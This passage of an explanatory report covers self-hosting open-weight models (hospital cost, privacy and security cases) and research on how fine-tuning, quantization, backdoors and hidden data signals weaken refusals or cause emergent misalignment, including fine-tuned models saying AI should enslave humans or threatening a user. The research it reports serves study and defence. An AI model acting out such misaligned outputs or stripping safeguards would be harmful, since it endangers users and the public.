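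K2.6's weights take up 595 gigabytes, so the hospital spreads them across eight Nvidia H200 chips. In the usual method, tensor parallelism, each chip holds a slice of every large table of weights and does its share of each multiplication. The chips combine their results many times for every token, so slow connections between them slow the whole server. Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026), in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, attribute the modest speed at University Hospital Bonn to such connections. DeepSeek-R1 generated about 25 tokens a second there on eight older A100 chips.

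Long documents cause a separate delay because the model must process all of the input before it starts to answer. At Hokkaido, the first token arrived after 0.26 seconds for an input of about 1,100 tokens and after 42 seconds for one of about 246,000.

### When self-hosting is cheaper

An idle server costs nearly as much as a busy one. Suppose an organisation pays a fixed cost of *F* a month for its server and a running cost of *e* for each million tokens, while a hosting company charges *p* per million. Self-hosting is then cheaper above

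*F* / (*p* − *e*)

million tokens a month.

The running cost is mostly electricity and is usually small. Hokkaido's eight chips drew 2,337 watts while handling sixteen requests at 908 tokens a second. That is about 0.7 kilowatt-hours per million output tokens, or 11 cents at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. Cooling and the rest of the server would add to this.

In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents*, Peng, Lin and Lee (2026) give prices for the other two terms. They say the smallest server that can run a four-bit version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has four Nvidia B200 chips, which rent for $16 an hour in total, or $10,752 for 28 days. Rent normally covers electricity, so *e* is about zero. Hosted GLM-5.2 costs $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, so *p* depends on the ratio of input to output tokens.

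| Kind of use | Hosted price per million tokens | Break-even volume per 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Two input tokens for each output token | $2.40 | 4.5 billion tokens |
| Coding agent, nearly all input | $1.40 | 7.7 billion tokens |
| Coding agent, with a 90% discount on repeated input | $0.31 | 35 billion tokens |

Coding agents resend much of the same text with every request. The last row assumes that 86% of the input is repeated, the share Peng and colleagues measured on their own server, and that the host discounts repeated input as much as Anthropic does. Actual discounts may be smaller.

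With two input tokens for each output token, a clinic that used 100 million tokens in 28 days would pay a host $240. Its own server would cost $10,752, or about $108 per million tokens. A company that used 10 billion tokens in the same period would pay a host $24,000 and save more than half by running the server itself. But the server would have to generate nearly 1,400 output tokens a second continuously, a rate Peng and colleagues didn't test.

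In one study, a developer at the Taiwanese electronics company Pegatron used about 900 million tokens in 28 days on the local model. At hosted prices for GLM-5.2, that would have cost roughly $1,300 if nearly all the tokens were input. Pegatron would need eight or nine such developers sharing a server to make it cheaper than the hosted model, and many more if the host gave a large discount for repeated text.

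Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, found that the cost per token falls sharply as use rises. On one rented H100 chip, an 8-billion-weight Llama model cost $7.60 per million output tokens at one request a second, $0.79 at ten, and $0.31 at full load, where answers took several seconds to start. Even one request a second is a lot for a hospital. In the busiest hour of the Bonn trial, 22 radiologists sent 40 requests, or one every 90 seconds.

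Many published comparisons make self-hosting look better than this because they compare the cost of running an open-weight model on a company's own server with the price of a closed model. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) estimates that a large conversational assistant would cost about $200,000 a year to self-host and $6 million through a closed provider. Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) calculate in *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* that the hardware for a small model pays for itself within about three months, and the hardware for a large one in 4 to 69 months. Both papers leave out staff costs, and Pan and colleagues assume that the hardware is fully used during working hours. A company could get much of the same saving by renting an open-weight model from a host, so only the rest of the saving comes from self-hosting.

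Buying the hardware is also expensive. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the cost of a server with eight B300 chips at $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance. That is about $16,900 a month, and an engineer who cost $10,000 a month would raise it by more than half.

For small models that fit on a $2,000 gaming card, *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) estimates electricity at no more than half a cent per million tokens, plus one to five cents for the hardware when its price is spread over two years. Those figures assume heavy use, but a clinic can afford to leave a $2,000 card idle for most of the day. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026), a small model fine-tuned on a similar card, with 24 gigabytes of memory, matched a leading hosted model at extracting facts from radiology reports.

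### Two hospitals and a manufacturer

Hokkaido University Hospital put its system on the hospital network on 14 September 2026. Patient data is not allowed to leave that network, so the staff couldn't use an outside service. Enda and colleagues chose K2.6 over two other open-weight models mainly because it could read scanned forms and left enough memory for several users. K2.6 scored 480 out of 500 on Japan's 2026 medical licensing examination, 13 points below the best closed models.

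They also gave it 180 questions about hospital manuals, billing rules and clinical guidelines. It answered 10.7% correctly without the documents, 81.3% when a program supplied the results of a single search, and 97.2% when it could search the documents itself and run small programs. Nearly all the improvement over the single search came from questions that involved counting or filtering. The developers wrote the questions, and they didn't tune the search, so the gap might be smaller against a better one. (They drafted the questions with Claude, a closed model, which was no problem because the documents contained no patient data.)

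The system isn't connected to the hospital's electronic records, so staff have to export data and attach it to their requests. When the developers asked it to chart patient falls, it returned the finished chart in only two of four runs. The developers haven't yet measured whether it saves doctors time or affects patients.

In July 2025, University Hospital Bonn tested a compressed version of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights, with 22 radiologists for a week. The radiologists gave its translations of reports a median quality score of 9.5 out of 10, and none reported a critical error in them. The conclusions it wrote from a list of findings scored 6, and three of the 16 people who tried this task reported at least one error that could have harmed a patient. These results don't include errors the radiologists didn't notice. The hospital now offers the system to more than 10,000 employees.

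Besides buying a server, the hospital had to accept several conditions to get permission. Bonn's data protection officer limited the storage of chats to 30 days, and its information security officer required a live audit. The works council agreed on condition that use stay voluntary and that the hospital not use statistics to monitor employees. Staff must also pass an AI course before they can log in. Under these conditions, the hospital may process records without removing patients' names. Nowak and colleagues write that hospitals in many countries don't allow this with outside services.

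Pegatron's results were worse. Its developer worked for 28 days with Claude Opus through Anthropic's service, then for 28 days with GLM-5.1 and 5.2 on the company's own hardware. The share of code changes that were repairs rose from 45.9% to 74.9%. The developer also switched agent software, and the order of the two periods may have mattered, so Peng and colleagues don't attribute the difference to the model alone. The combined cost of labour and computing was 40% lower with the local setup if the developer was charged only for a share of the server, but 44% higher if he was its only user.

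Both hospitals wanted to use AI on records they wouldn't send outside, and cost doesn't seem to have been the main motive at either. This fits Pan and colleagues' conclusion that running large models in-house makes sense mainly for very heavy users and for organisations with strict data residency rules.

### Privacy without holding the weights

With regional hosting, a provider runs the model in a data centre in the customer's own country or region. This determines where the data is held, but an American provider could still receive an order under section 2713. A European company with no American parent is much less exposed, and it can host an open-weight model without the developer's cooperation. The hospital then benefits from published weights even though someone else holds them, but the host's computers still process readable text.

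In a no-retention contract, the provider promises not to keep prompts and answers after it has responded. This leaves little for a court to demand or an intruder to steal later. But the provider still handles the text while the model runs, and customers mostly have to trust that it keeps nothing.

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep the operator from reading the data. The processor encrypts part of its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. Before a hospital sends any records, its computer requests a signed fingerprint from the chip of the software running in the protected area, a step called attestation. If the fingerprint matches a version the hospital trusts, the computer sends the records encrypted, and only the protected software can decrypt them. Nvidia's data-centre chips have supported this since the H100. The hospital still has to trust the chipmaker and the protected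 software, and researchers with physical access to the machine have broken some of these systems.

The same hardware can hide a closed model's weights from the customer. A provider could therefore offer a hospital strong privacy, even on the hospital's own premises, without publishing the weights.

| Arrangement | Data stays in the country | Protected from foreign orders | Unreadable to outsiders | Safe from cut-off |
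|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional hosting by an American company | Yes | No | No | No |
| Open-weight model on a local company's servers | Yes | Mostly | No | Partly, by switching hosts |
| No-retention contract | Only if the contract requires it | Partly | Partly | No |
| Closed model with confidential computing | Depends on the data centre | Mostly | Yes, if the hardware holds | No |
| Open-weight model on the organisation's own server | Yes | Mostly | Yes, if well secured | Yes |

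Holding the weights makes the clearest difference to the last need, keeping the service running. A closed provider can promise to do this, but a government can order it to stop, or it can go bankrupt. For the other three needs, a closed provider can come fairly close to what holding the weights offers by combining a local data centre with confidential computing.

A provider that can't read its customers' requests can't check them for misuse unless it runs its filters inside the protected area. A no-retention contract also makes repeated misuse harder to notice. If most customers demanded strong privacy, closed services would lose part of their safety advantage over downloadable weights.

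### The risks of running one's own server

A file of weights contains only numbers and can't send anything to the company that made it, but the programs around it can. Hokkaido's developers removed web search from their chat software and replaced the browser's cloud speech recognition, which would have sent patients' voices outside. In Bonn, firewall rules block outgoing connections to all but approved addresses inside the hospital, and the system shuts itself down if a forbidden connection becomes possible. It detected no outside connections during the trial. Nowak and colleagues warn that local hosting alone doesn't rule out leaks, because faulty software or a wrong setting can expose records.

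Many people who run models themselves take far less care. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular free program for local models, in 130 countries over 293 days. Ollama accepts requests only from its own machine by default, but changing one setting opens it to the internet.

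These servers weren't all online at once. More than a third appeared in the scans only once, and a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Most ran fairly small models, and many were on home or telecom networks, so the count is little evidence of how well hospitals protect their own servers. The share of Ollama users who make this mistake is also unknown, because nobody knows how many users there are.

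Unprotected servers still put their owners at risk. Strangers can use them to write spam or scam messages at the owner's expense. If the model can search private documents, strangers may be able to get the contents by asking for them. About 48% of the servers advertised tool use, which might let an outsider run code or reach other systems. SentinelLABS couldn't identify the type of network for 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method, which makes it harder to warn the owners.

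Serving programs can have security flaws too. A flaw that Ollama's developers fixed in 2024 let attackers run their own code on exposed servers. The same few programs and file formats are so common that a single flaw could affect many organisations. A closed provider can update its own machines the day it finds a flaw, but an organisation with its own server has to install the fix itself, and also has to check that nobody has tampered with the model files.

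Nobody outside the organisation watches for misuse either, so the organisation has to do it, which can conflict with its other duties. Bonn keeps chats for at most 30 days and has promised not to monitor its employees with usage statistics. These limits protect patients and staff but would make it harder to spot an employee who misused the model.

A small clinic with no security staff may therefore keep its records safer with a well-run hosting company than on its own server, even though more outsiders can technically reach the data. A large university hospital can do what Bonn did, and Bonn has published its software for others to reuse.

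### What would settle the question

Someone could plant invented patient records in three systems: an open-weight model on a hospital's server, the same model at a regional host, and a closed model with confidential computing. Security testers would then try to read the records, first as outside attackers and then with the same access as the operator's staff. If they couldn't read the records in the closed system, and data protection officers approved it for real patients, privacy would no longer be much of a reason to publish weights.

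Organisations that self-host could also report which of the four needs they couldn't meet otherwise. A better closed service would probably help if most named location or confidentiality, but it wouldn't help if most mainly feared losing access, because they would want independence from the provider.

It also matters how new the model has to be. K2.6 was already five months old when Hokkaido's system went live, and the hospital's server doesn't have enough memory for Kimi K3. If developers stopped publishing their best models, Hokkaido would lose only the chance to upgrade, which would matter more the further K2.6 fell behind what doctors need.

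## Whether modified copies stay as safe as the original

A hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own records often ends up with a model that refuses fewer harmful requests than the original, even if nothing in the records is harmful. The loss ranges from almost none to most of the model's refusals. Compressing a model to four bits can also reduce refusals, though some common four-bit files hardly change them. The developer's safety tests of the original model are therefore a poor guide to the safety of the copies people run.

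How much this matters depends on the use. A model that only assigns triage levels for nurses will rarely get harmful requests, but a homework helper for teenagers probably will get some. The company that built the helper may be relying on refusals that its own fine-tuning has weakened.

### Fine-tuning that weakens refusals by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, gave two models 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning them on ordinary instruction-following examples. The share of requests that received an answer with the worst possible harm score rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's service, so the problem isn't limited to downloadable weights, although a closed provider can still apply its filters to a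 customer's fine-tuned model.

Fine-tuning raises the probability of the right answers in the new examples without protecting the model's refusals, so a change to the weights that improves triage can also weaken refusals. Some researchers think that refusals depend on a small set of patterns in the weights, which broad training easily overwrites. Others have found that changes affecting safety can't be cleanly separated from those affecting ability.

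*SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and up to five kinds of harmless training data. The table gives the share of harmful requests each model refused, averaged over seven tests.

| Model | Before | After mathematics | After code | After general instructions | After medicine | After law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 77.5% | 51.1% | 40.4% | 56.5% | 51.9% |
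| Llama 3.2 3B | 78.1% | 72.5% | 13.6% | 33.9% | 62.4% | 42.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 47.2% | 43.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.5% | 60.9% | 65.2% | 34.4% | not tested | not tested |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 combinations. Training on code removed most of Llama 3.2 3B's refusals and almost none of Qwen3's, so the subject of the training data doesn't predict the result. A single test doesn't predict it either, since Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.5% of the requests on one test and 22.1% on another after medical training. Each combination was trained only once, and other researchers have had different results. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in Llama 3.1 8B after training on school mathematics, which lowered the same model's refusal rate by less than three points here.

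Ordinary quality checks can miss a loss of safety. When Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, its medical knowledge score held steady, but its refusal rate on one safety test fell from 87.0% to 57.5%.

General safety tests can also miss problems. After training on 1,035 loan decisions, a model still refused 87.5% of ordinary harmful requests, down from 91.5%. But on prompts that pushed it to break fair-lending rules, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that cited a protected trait such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The fair-lending percentages fit a test of only 24 prompts, so refusals may have dropped from just two to none. The original model was clearly unfit for lending decisions too.

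Refusal counts also don't measure how harmful a model's answers are when it doesn't refuse. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini could give more toxic answers to the few harmful requests it didn't refuse, including a threat to kill the user for voting.

The best counter-evidence comes from published models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall difference in safety. Seven did better than their counterparts. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Perhaps some of the developers included safety examples in their training. Most experiments on accidental loss of safety deliberately leave these out.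 A hospital that fine-tunes a model without thinking about refusals is probably doing something closer to those experiments.

### When narrow training changes a model broadly

Researchers have also found that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example starts giving harmful answers to innocent questions about other subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe experiments they first made public in February 2025. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to questions such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some said AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave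 them about 50% of the time.

The same flawed code had much less effect when the requests in the training data openly asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than the code itself. Another possible explanation is that a model uses the same internal features for many kinds of bad behaviour, so training that strengthens one kind strengthens the rest. The models trained on insecure code still refused most openly harmful requests, so a test of refusals alone could miss this fault.

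The 20% figure overstates how common the effect is, because it comes from eight questions the researchers picked for their interesting answers. On 48 questions they had chosen beforehand, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites another study of open-weight models that found rates well under 1%.

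Fine-tuning on bad advice misaligns models more than fine-tuning on bad code. All 12 of Schreiber and Goldstein's models became misaligned after training on reckless medical advice, though some of the test questions were about safety and harm. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found that models gave misaligned answers 27% to 35% of the time after training on harmful medical, financial or sports advice.

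Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tried 13 kinds of bad training data on eight open-weight models. They measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, and left out test questions on the subject of the training. For each behaviour they calculated

(new rate − old rate) ÷ (1 − old rate),

which is the share of the remaining room for bad behaviour that the training used up. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, gives 0.5.

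The averages ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B. Ministral also lost nearly seven points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. In the Qwen model, the adapter changed the attention part of only 16 of the 64 layers, which may have made the training less effective.

Domingues and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and how much it was affected, but Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were affected more. The two results may be compatible, because Domingues and colleagues' largest model had 70 billion weights, far below the size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw consistent effects from insecure code.

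For an organisation with decent training data, emergent misalignment is probably a much smaller risk than lost refusals. When Domingues and colleagues trained the same models on good answers to the same prompts, behaviour hardly changed. Since four of the eight behaviours they measured involve abusive or dangerous content, this also suggests that harmless fine-tuning doesn't have to weaken safety. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that harmful medical advice shifted behaviour far more than correct advice did.

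Real records contain some bad examples, however, and diluting them may only hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% good conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, but this rose to 22.3% when the same questions came with instructions that resembled a coding task. Further training on 10,000 good examples didn't fully remove the effect from models trained on insecure code. If a software company's training data contains flawed code, its model could therefore pass the usual tests and still give bad answers in the kind of work it was trained to do.

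### What compression does to refusals

Quantization slightly changes nearly every weight without training the model on new examples. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 45 quantized copies of six small models with the originals or the most precise copies available. Another AI model judged which answers were refusals. The first six rows of the table are GGUF formats.

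| Format | Nominal bits per weight | Copies tested | Largest change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 points |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 1.8 points |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 points |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 points |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 points |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 points |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 points |

Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies lost between 12 and 68 points on Kadadekar's direct measure of refusals, while their text quality stayed about the same. The worst was a one-billion-weight Llama model whose text quality score rose by eight points, so someone who checked only quality would have approved it. Q4_K_M did far better at a similar size, but Kadadekar still rejected one of its six copies after further safety checks.

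Compression can also make a model refuse more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that the original Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45.0% of a set of harmful requests written to get around refusals, and a four-bit copy with 34.8%. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Compression had the opposite effect on Qwen2.5-3B, whose harmful answers rose from 18.0% to 24.2% in a test that made refusing harder. A third model showed no significant change.

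To find out why, Kaya shuffled the rounding errors among the weights, keeping their overall size the same. On average, the shuffled errors had almost no effect. The real errors had an effect roughly proportional to their size, and reversing the errors reversed the effect. A model's refusals therefore depend on exactly how a program rounded its weights, not just on the number of bits. As in Kadadekar's study, Q4_K_M made little difference to the two models that other four-bit versions had changed.

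Even the same quantization method can give different results. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B fell 23 points, while Kaya's AWQ copy of that model didn't show the change he had found with simpler rounding. Kadadekar and Kaya used different software and prompts. Such differences may explain why earlier surveys disagree. *Q-resafe* (2025) found that every quantization method it tried lowered safety, while *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability of Large Language Models* (2025) found that the effect depended on the model.

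Accuracy is also a poor guide to safety in medicine. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its score on one set of medical questions best of the models tested at four bits, but lost the most on a test of medical safety. Compressing the keys and values that a model stores for its context carries a separate risk. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found that a Qwen model's refusals collapsed at six bits, Mistral-7B's at four, and those of the Llama and Gemma models only at two.

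Most of this evidence comes from models with fewer than ten billion weights, so it supports few conclusions about near-frontier models. Kimi K3 partly avoids the problem because Moonshot published it at four bits, so anyone who tests the official files is testing the compressed model.

Quantization may also bring back knowledge that a developer tried to remove. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that models trained to forget certain material could recall much of it after quantization. This training often changes the weights only slightly, to avoid damaging the rest of the model, and the rounding in quantization can erase such small changes. A developer that relies on this training to remove knowledge should therefore test the quantized versions too.

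### Downloads with hidden faults

Anyone who checks can see accidental changes, but someone can also hide a fault on purpose. Kaya cites research by Egashira and colleagues showing that a model can behave well at full precision and badly once a user quantizes it. Testing only the downloaded file does not protect against this, but testing the quantized copy may catch the fault.

Other faults appear only when a request contains a particular trigger, such as a certain word. Betley and colleagues produced models with faults of this kind. A tester who doesn't know the trigger will probably miss the fault, so users also need to know where a model came from.

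Users often can't find out whether a modified copy is as safe as the original. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 models on Hugging Face whose pages named one of four small models as their base. One person may fine-tune a model, another may merge it with a second model, and a third may quantize the result and upload it under a new name. Casper and colleagues warn that anyone in such a chain can introduce harmful behaviour, and that it becomes hard to tell who is responsible.

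Unintentional flaws in a popular base model also spread to its modified copies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists these inherited flaws as an accident risk, because a fix reaches only the developers who choose to adopt it.

A fault can pass from one model to another through training data, even if no model files are copied between them. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 write sequences of numbers, and removed any with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in practice. But many fine-tuners train on another model's answers, and screening those answers may not make them safe to use.

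The file format is a separate, more ordinary danger. Python's pickle format, which AI developers long used for weights, lets a file include instructions that run when someone opens it. The safetensors format holds only numbers and labels, so opening a safetensors file runs no code. The format doesn't protect against a badly behaved model, or against the short programs that come with many downloads, including K3's.

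### Testing and repairing a copy

The most useful precaution is to test the exact copy that will go into service, after all fine-tuning and compression, with the instructions and software it will use there. The tester should run the original on the same requests and compare overall rates, because single answers are too unstable to be very informative. In Kaya's study, even eight-bit copies got a different verdict from the original on 3% to 10% of requests, though the overall rate did not change significantly.

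The requests should include some from the organisation's own field, as the lending case shows, and some that resemble the training data, because of what Dubiński and colleagues found.

Simple ways of mixing safety examples into the training data help only partly. When Qi and colleagues included 250 examples of refusing harmful requests in GPT-3.5's training data, the share of worst-scoring answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, still about four times the original model's 5.5%. Including 1,000 examples did no better, at 22.1%.

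Newer methods can do much more. Seth and colleagues compared three kinds of repair, using software they built. The first adjusts the fine-tuned model with a calculation that takes seconds. The second repeats the fine-tuning in a way that protects refusals, and the third trains the fine-tuned model to stop giving harmful answers.

| Refusal rate | Llama 3.1 8B, law | Llama 3.2 3B, code |
|---|---|---|
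| Original model | 80.3% | 78.1% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 51.9% | 13.6% |
| Quick adjustment | 72.8% | 68.0% |
| Protected fine-tuning | 93.6% | 89.0% |
| Further training against harmful answers | 82.8% | 99.1% |

Several other methods for protecting refusals during fine-tuning did worse than these, barely beating ordinary fine-tuning and failing to carry over to other model families. One repair method reduced a model's score on school mathematics to zero. A refusal rate of 99.1%, well above the original's, may also mean that the model now refuses reasonable requests, which the average in the table doesn't measure. An organisation that repairs a model therefore has to retest the model's usefulness as well as its safety.

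Stopping training earlier is an easy way to reduce emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it in five of the seven training runs where insecure code caused it, by stopping once the model had learned at least 90% of the task. This never worked for reckless medical advice, where misalignment appeared early. Betley and colleagues are more doubtful about early stopping in general, because the model they tracked kept improving at its task after misalignment had begun to grow.

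Signed files let a user check that a download is exactly what a named publisher released. This guards against impostors and tampering in transit, but an honest publisher can still sign a model that has stopped refusing most of the requests the original refused. A signature on the original also doesn't cover a version that someone else has quantized, so it is safer to download the signed original and quantize it in-house.

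An organisation can also put its own filter around the model. Fine-tuning the main model doesn't weaken the filter, because the filter is a separate program. Filters made a large difference in Concordia AI's shutdown test, but that test didn't cover harmful requests. Seth and colleagues added a filter to their lending system but didn't report how much it contributed. There is still little evidence on how well filters make up for refusals lost in fine-tuning.

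All of this takes skill that a large hospital may have and a small clinic probably doesn't. Model developers could do some of the work for everyone by testing the most popular compressed formats and a few typical fine-tuned versions before release and publishing the results. Someone could also test a random sample of the thousands of derived models on Hugging Face, comparing each with its original. That would show whether what most users get is closer to the large losses in deliberate experiments or to the mixed results for published medical models.

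## Whether safeguards can survive in published weights

A developer can't stop a determined user from removing a published model's refusals. Making sure the model never learns the dangerous material works better. In one experiment, models trained on almost no text about dangerous biology resisted 10,000 steps of retraining, while independent testers have undone other safeguards within dozens or hundreds of steps. But this protection fails if the user puts the missing facts in the prompt, and it probably works less well for hacking than for biology.

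### Refusing and not knowing

Anyone with the weights and some technical skill can remove trained refusals at low cost. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes refusal training as often easy to reverse.

A model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, the first phase of training. Refusal training comes later and is much shorter. It teaches the model when to refuse but leaves most of its knowledge intact, so someone who removes the refusals gets that knowledge without having to supply any of it.

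A model trained without any text on a subject has no knowledge of it to withhold. After Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from a model's training data in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, the model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Anyone who wanted to make such a model useful to a doctor would have to collect accurate medical text and train the model on it.

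Teaching a model something new takes more work than removing its refusals, but one skilled person can do either and upload the result for others to use. A safeguard in published weights therefore has to withstand the most capable person willing to share a modified copy, even if the developer mainly wants to stop amateurs.

### How models behave as published

Some open-weight models rarely refuse hacking requests even before anyone modifies them. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks that the safety nonprofit SaferAI gave it, and none of the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. GLM-5.2's lack of refusals matters because SaferAI put the model only a few months behind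 Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in both fields.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, reached a slightly milder conclusion than SaferAI. It found that GLM-5.2's safeguards let the model help develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' safeguards did. This suggests they did block some, so SaferAI's result may partly reflect the tasks it chose. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 might be harder to trick with prompts than other Chinese open-weight models.

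Kimi K3 refused most of the unsafe requests in Agarwal's audit, but TechInformed reports that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploit development when the British and American institutes tested it.

In a broader pilot, Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. The models refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they warned about the danger but answered anyway. About a third of the responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would find.

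The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, planning and autonomous operations. Compliance ranged from 17% to 42% depending on the user's stated purpose, which users can lie about. Each test was a single request, so a persistent user could probably get the models to comply more often.

Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, did best, with China's MiniMax close behind. Whether a model was open or closed was not the main dividing line. Four closed models are too few for a reliable average, but Falcon3's result shows that a developer can publish a model that refuses well. It is harder to keep a model refusing after its weights are published. Two models in the pilot, whose safety training someone had deliberately removed, complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

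Closed models have serious weaknesses too. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are prompts that get around refusals on many subjects. The companies behind those models can at least block a jailbreak for everyone once they know about it.

### Filtering the training data

Data filtering removes dangerous material from the text before a model learns from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. For some models, they first removed text related to biological threats. To avoid handling dangerous material, they tested the models on harmless questions about related biology.

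The filter had two stages. First, a program searched every document for technical terms from a list, and about 91% of documents passed without further review because they contained too few of these terms. A small language model then read each flagged document and estimated how likely it was to be about the unwanted subject. The filter removed documents whose estimate was above a set threshold. The second stage took less than 1% as much computing as training the main model.

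The first stage alone flags a lot of harmless science. In the main phase of training, O'Brien and colleagues removed everything it flagged, which was 8.4% of documents. For one model, they used both stages in the final phase, which restored nearly half of the flagged documents.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the version of the test where they couldn't compare the possible answers, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore their knowledge of the filtered subject. That is a big advantage over refusals, which a hospital can weaken by accident when it trains a model on its own records.

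O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights after a small batch of examples), more than ten times as long as the best safeguards added after training.

However, 10,000 steps of retraining cost very little. They used about 300 million tokens, 0.055% of the number used in the original training, and took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips. At $4 an hour per chip, that costs $136. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

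The researchers think the harder part would be getting good text to train on. The harmless material they used and its tests cost their makers more than $200,000. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and get help from experts, and that dangerous material would be harder to assemble. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need. A group with experts who can assemble it may also need the model less.

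### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model can use facts it never learned if they are in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had read the summary of a particular paper. When they included the summary in the prompt, the filtered models did well. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up what it never learned, if the information is online.

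This may matter less than it seems, because a person who can find the right paper can also read it. But a model might find papers the person wouldn't, or explain how several fit together. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than non-experts do, and suspect that the same is true of models. If so, a filtered model would still be less helpful than one that knows the subject. They knew of no test of this on large models. The question has become more important now that people often use models as agents that search the web by themselves.

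The same weakness helps honest researchers. A vaccine laboratory that downloads a filtered model can give it the papers it needs without retraining it.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training text, hoping to make the subject harder to relearn. This gave no clear benefit over filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test. The false documents may have made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

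### Unlearning and training against tampering

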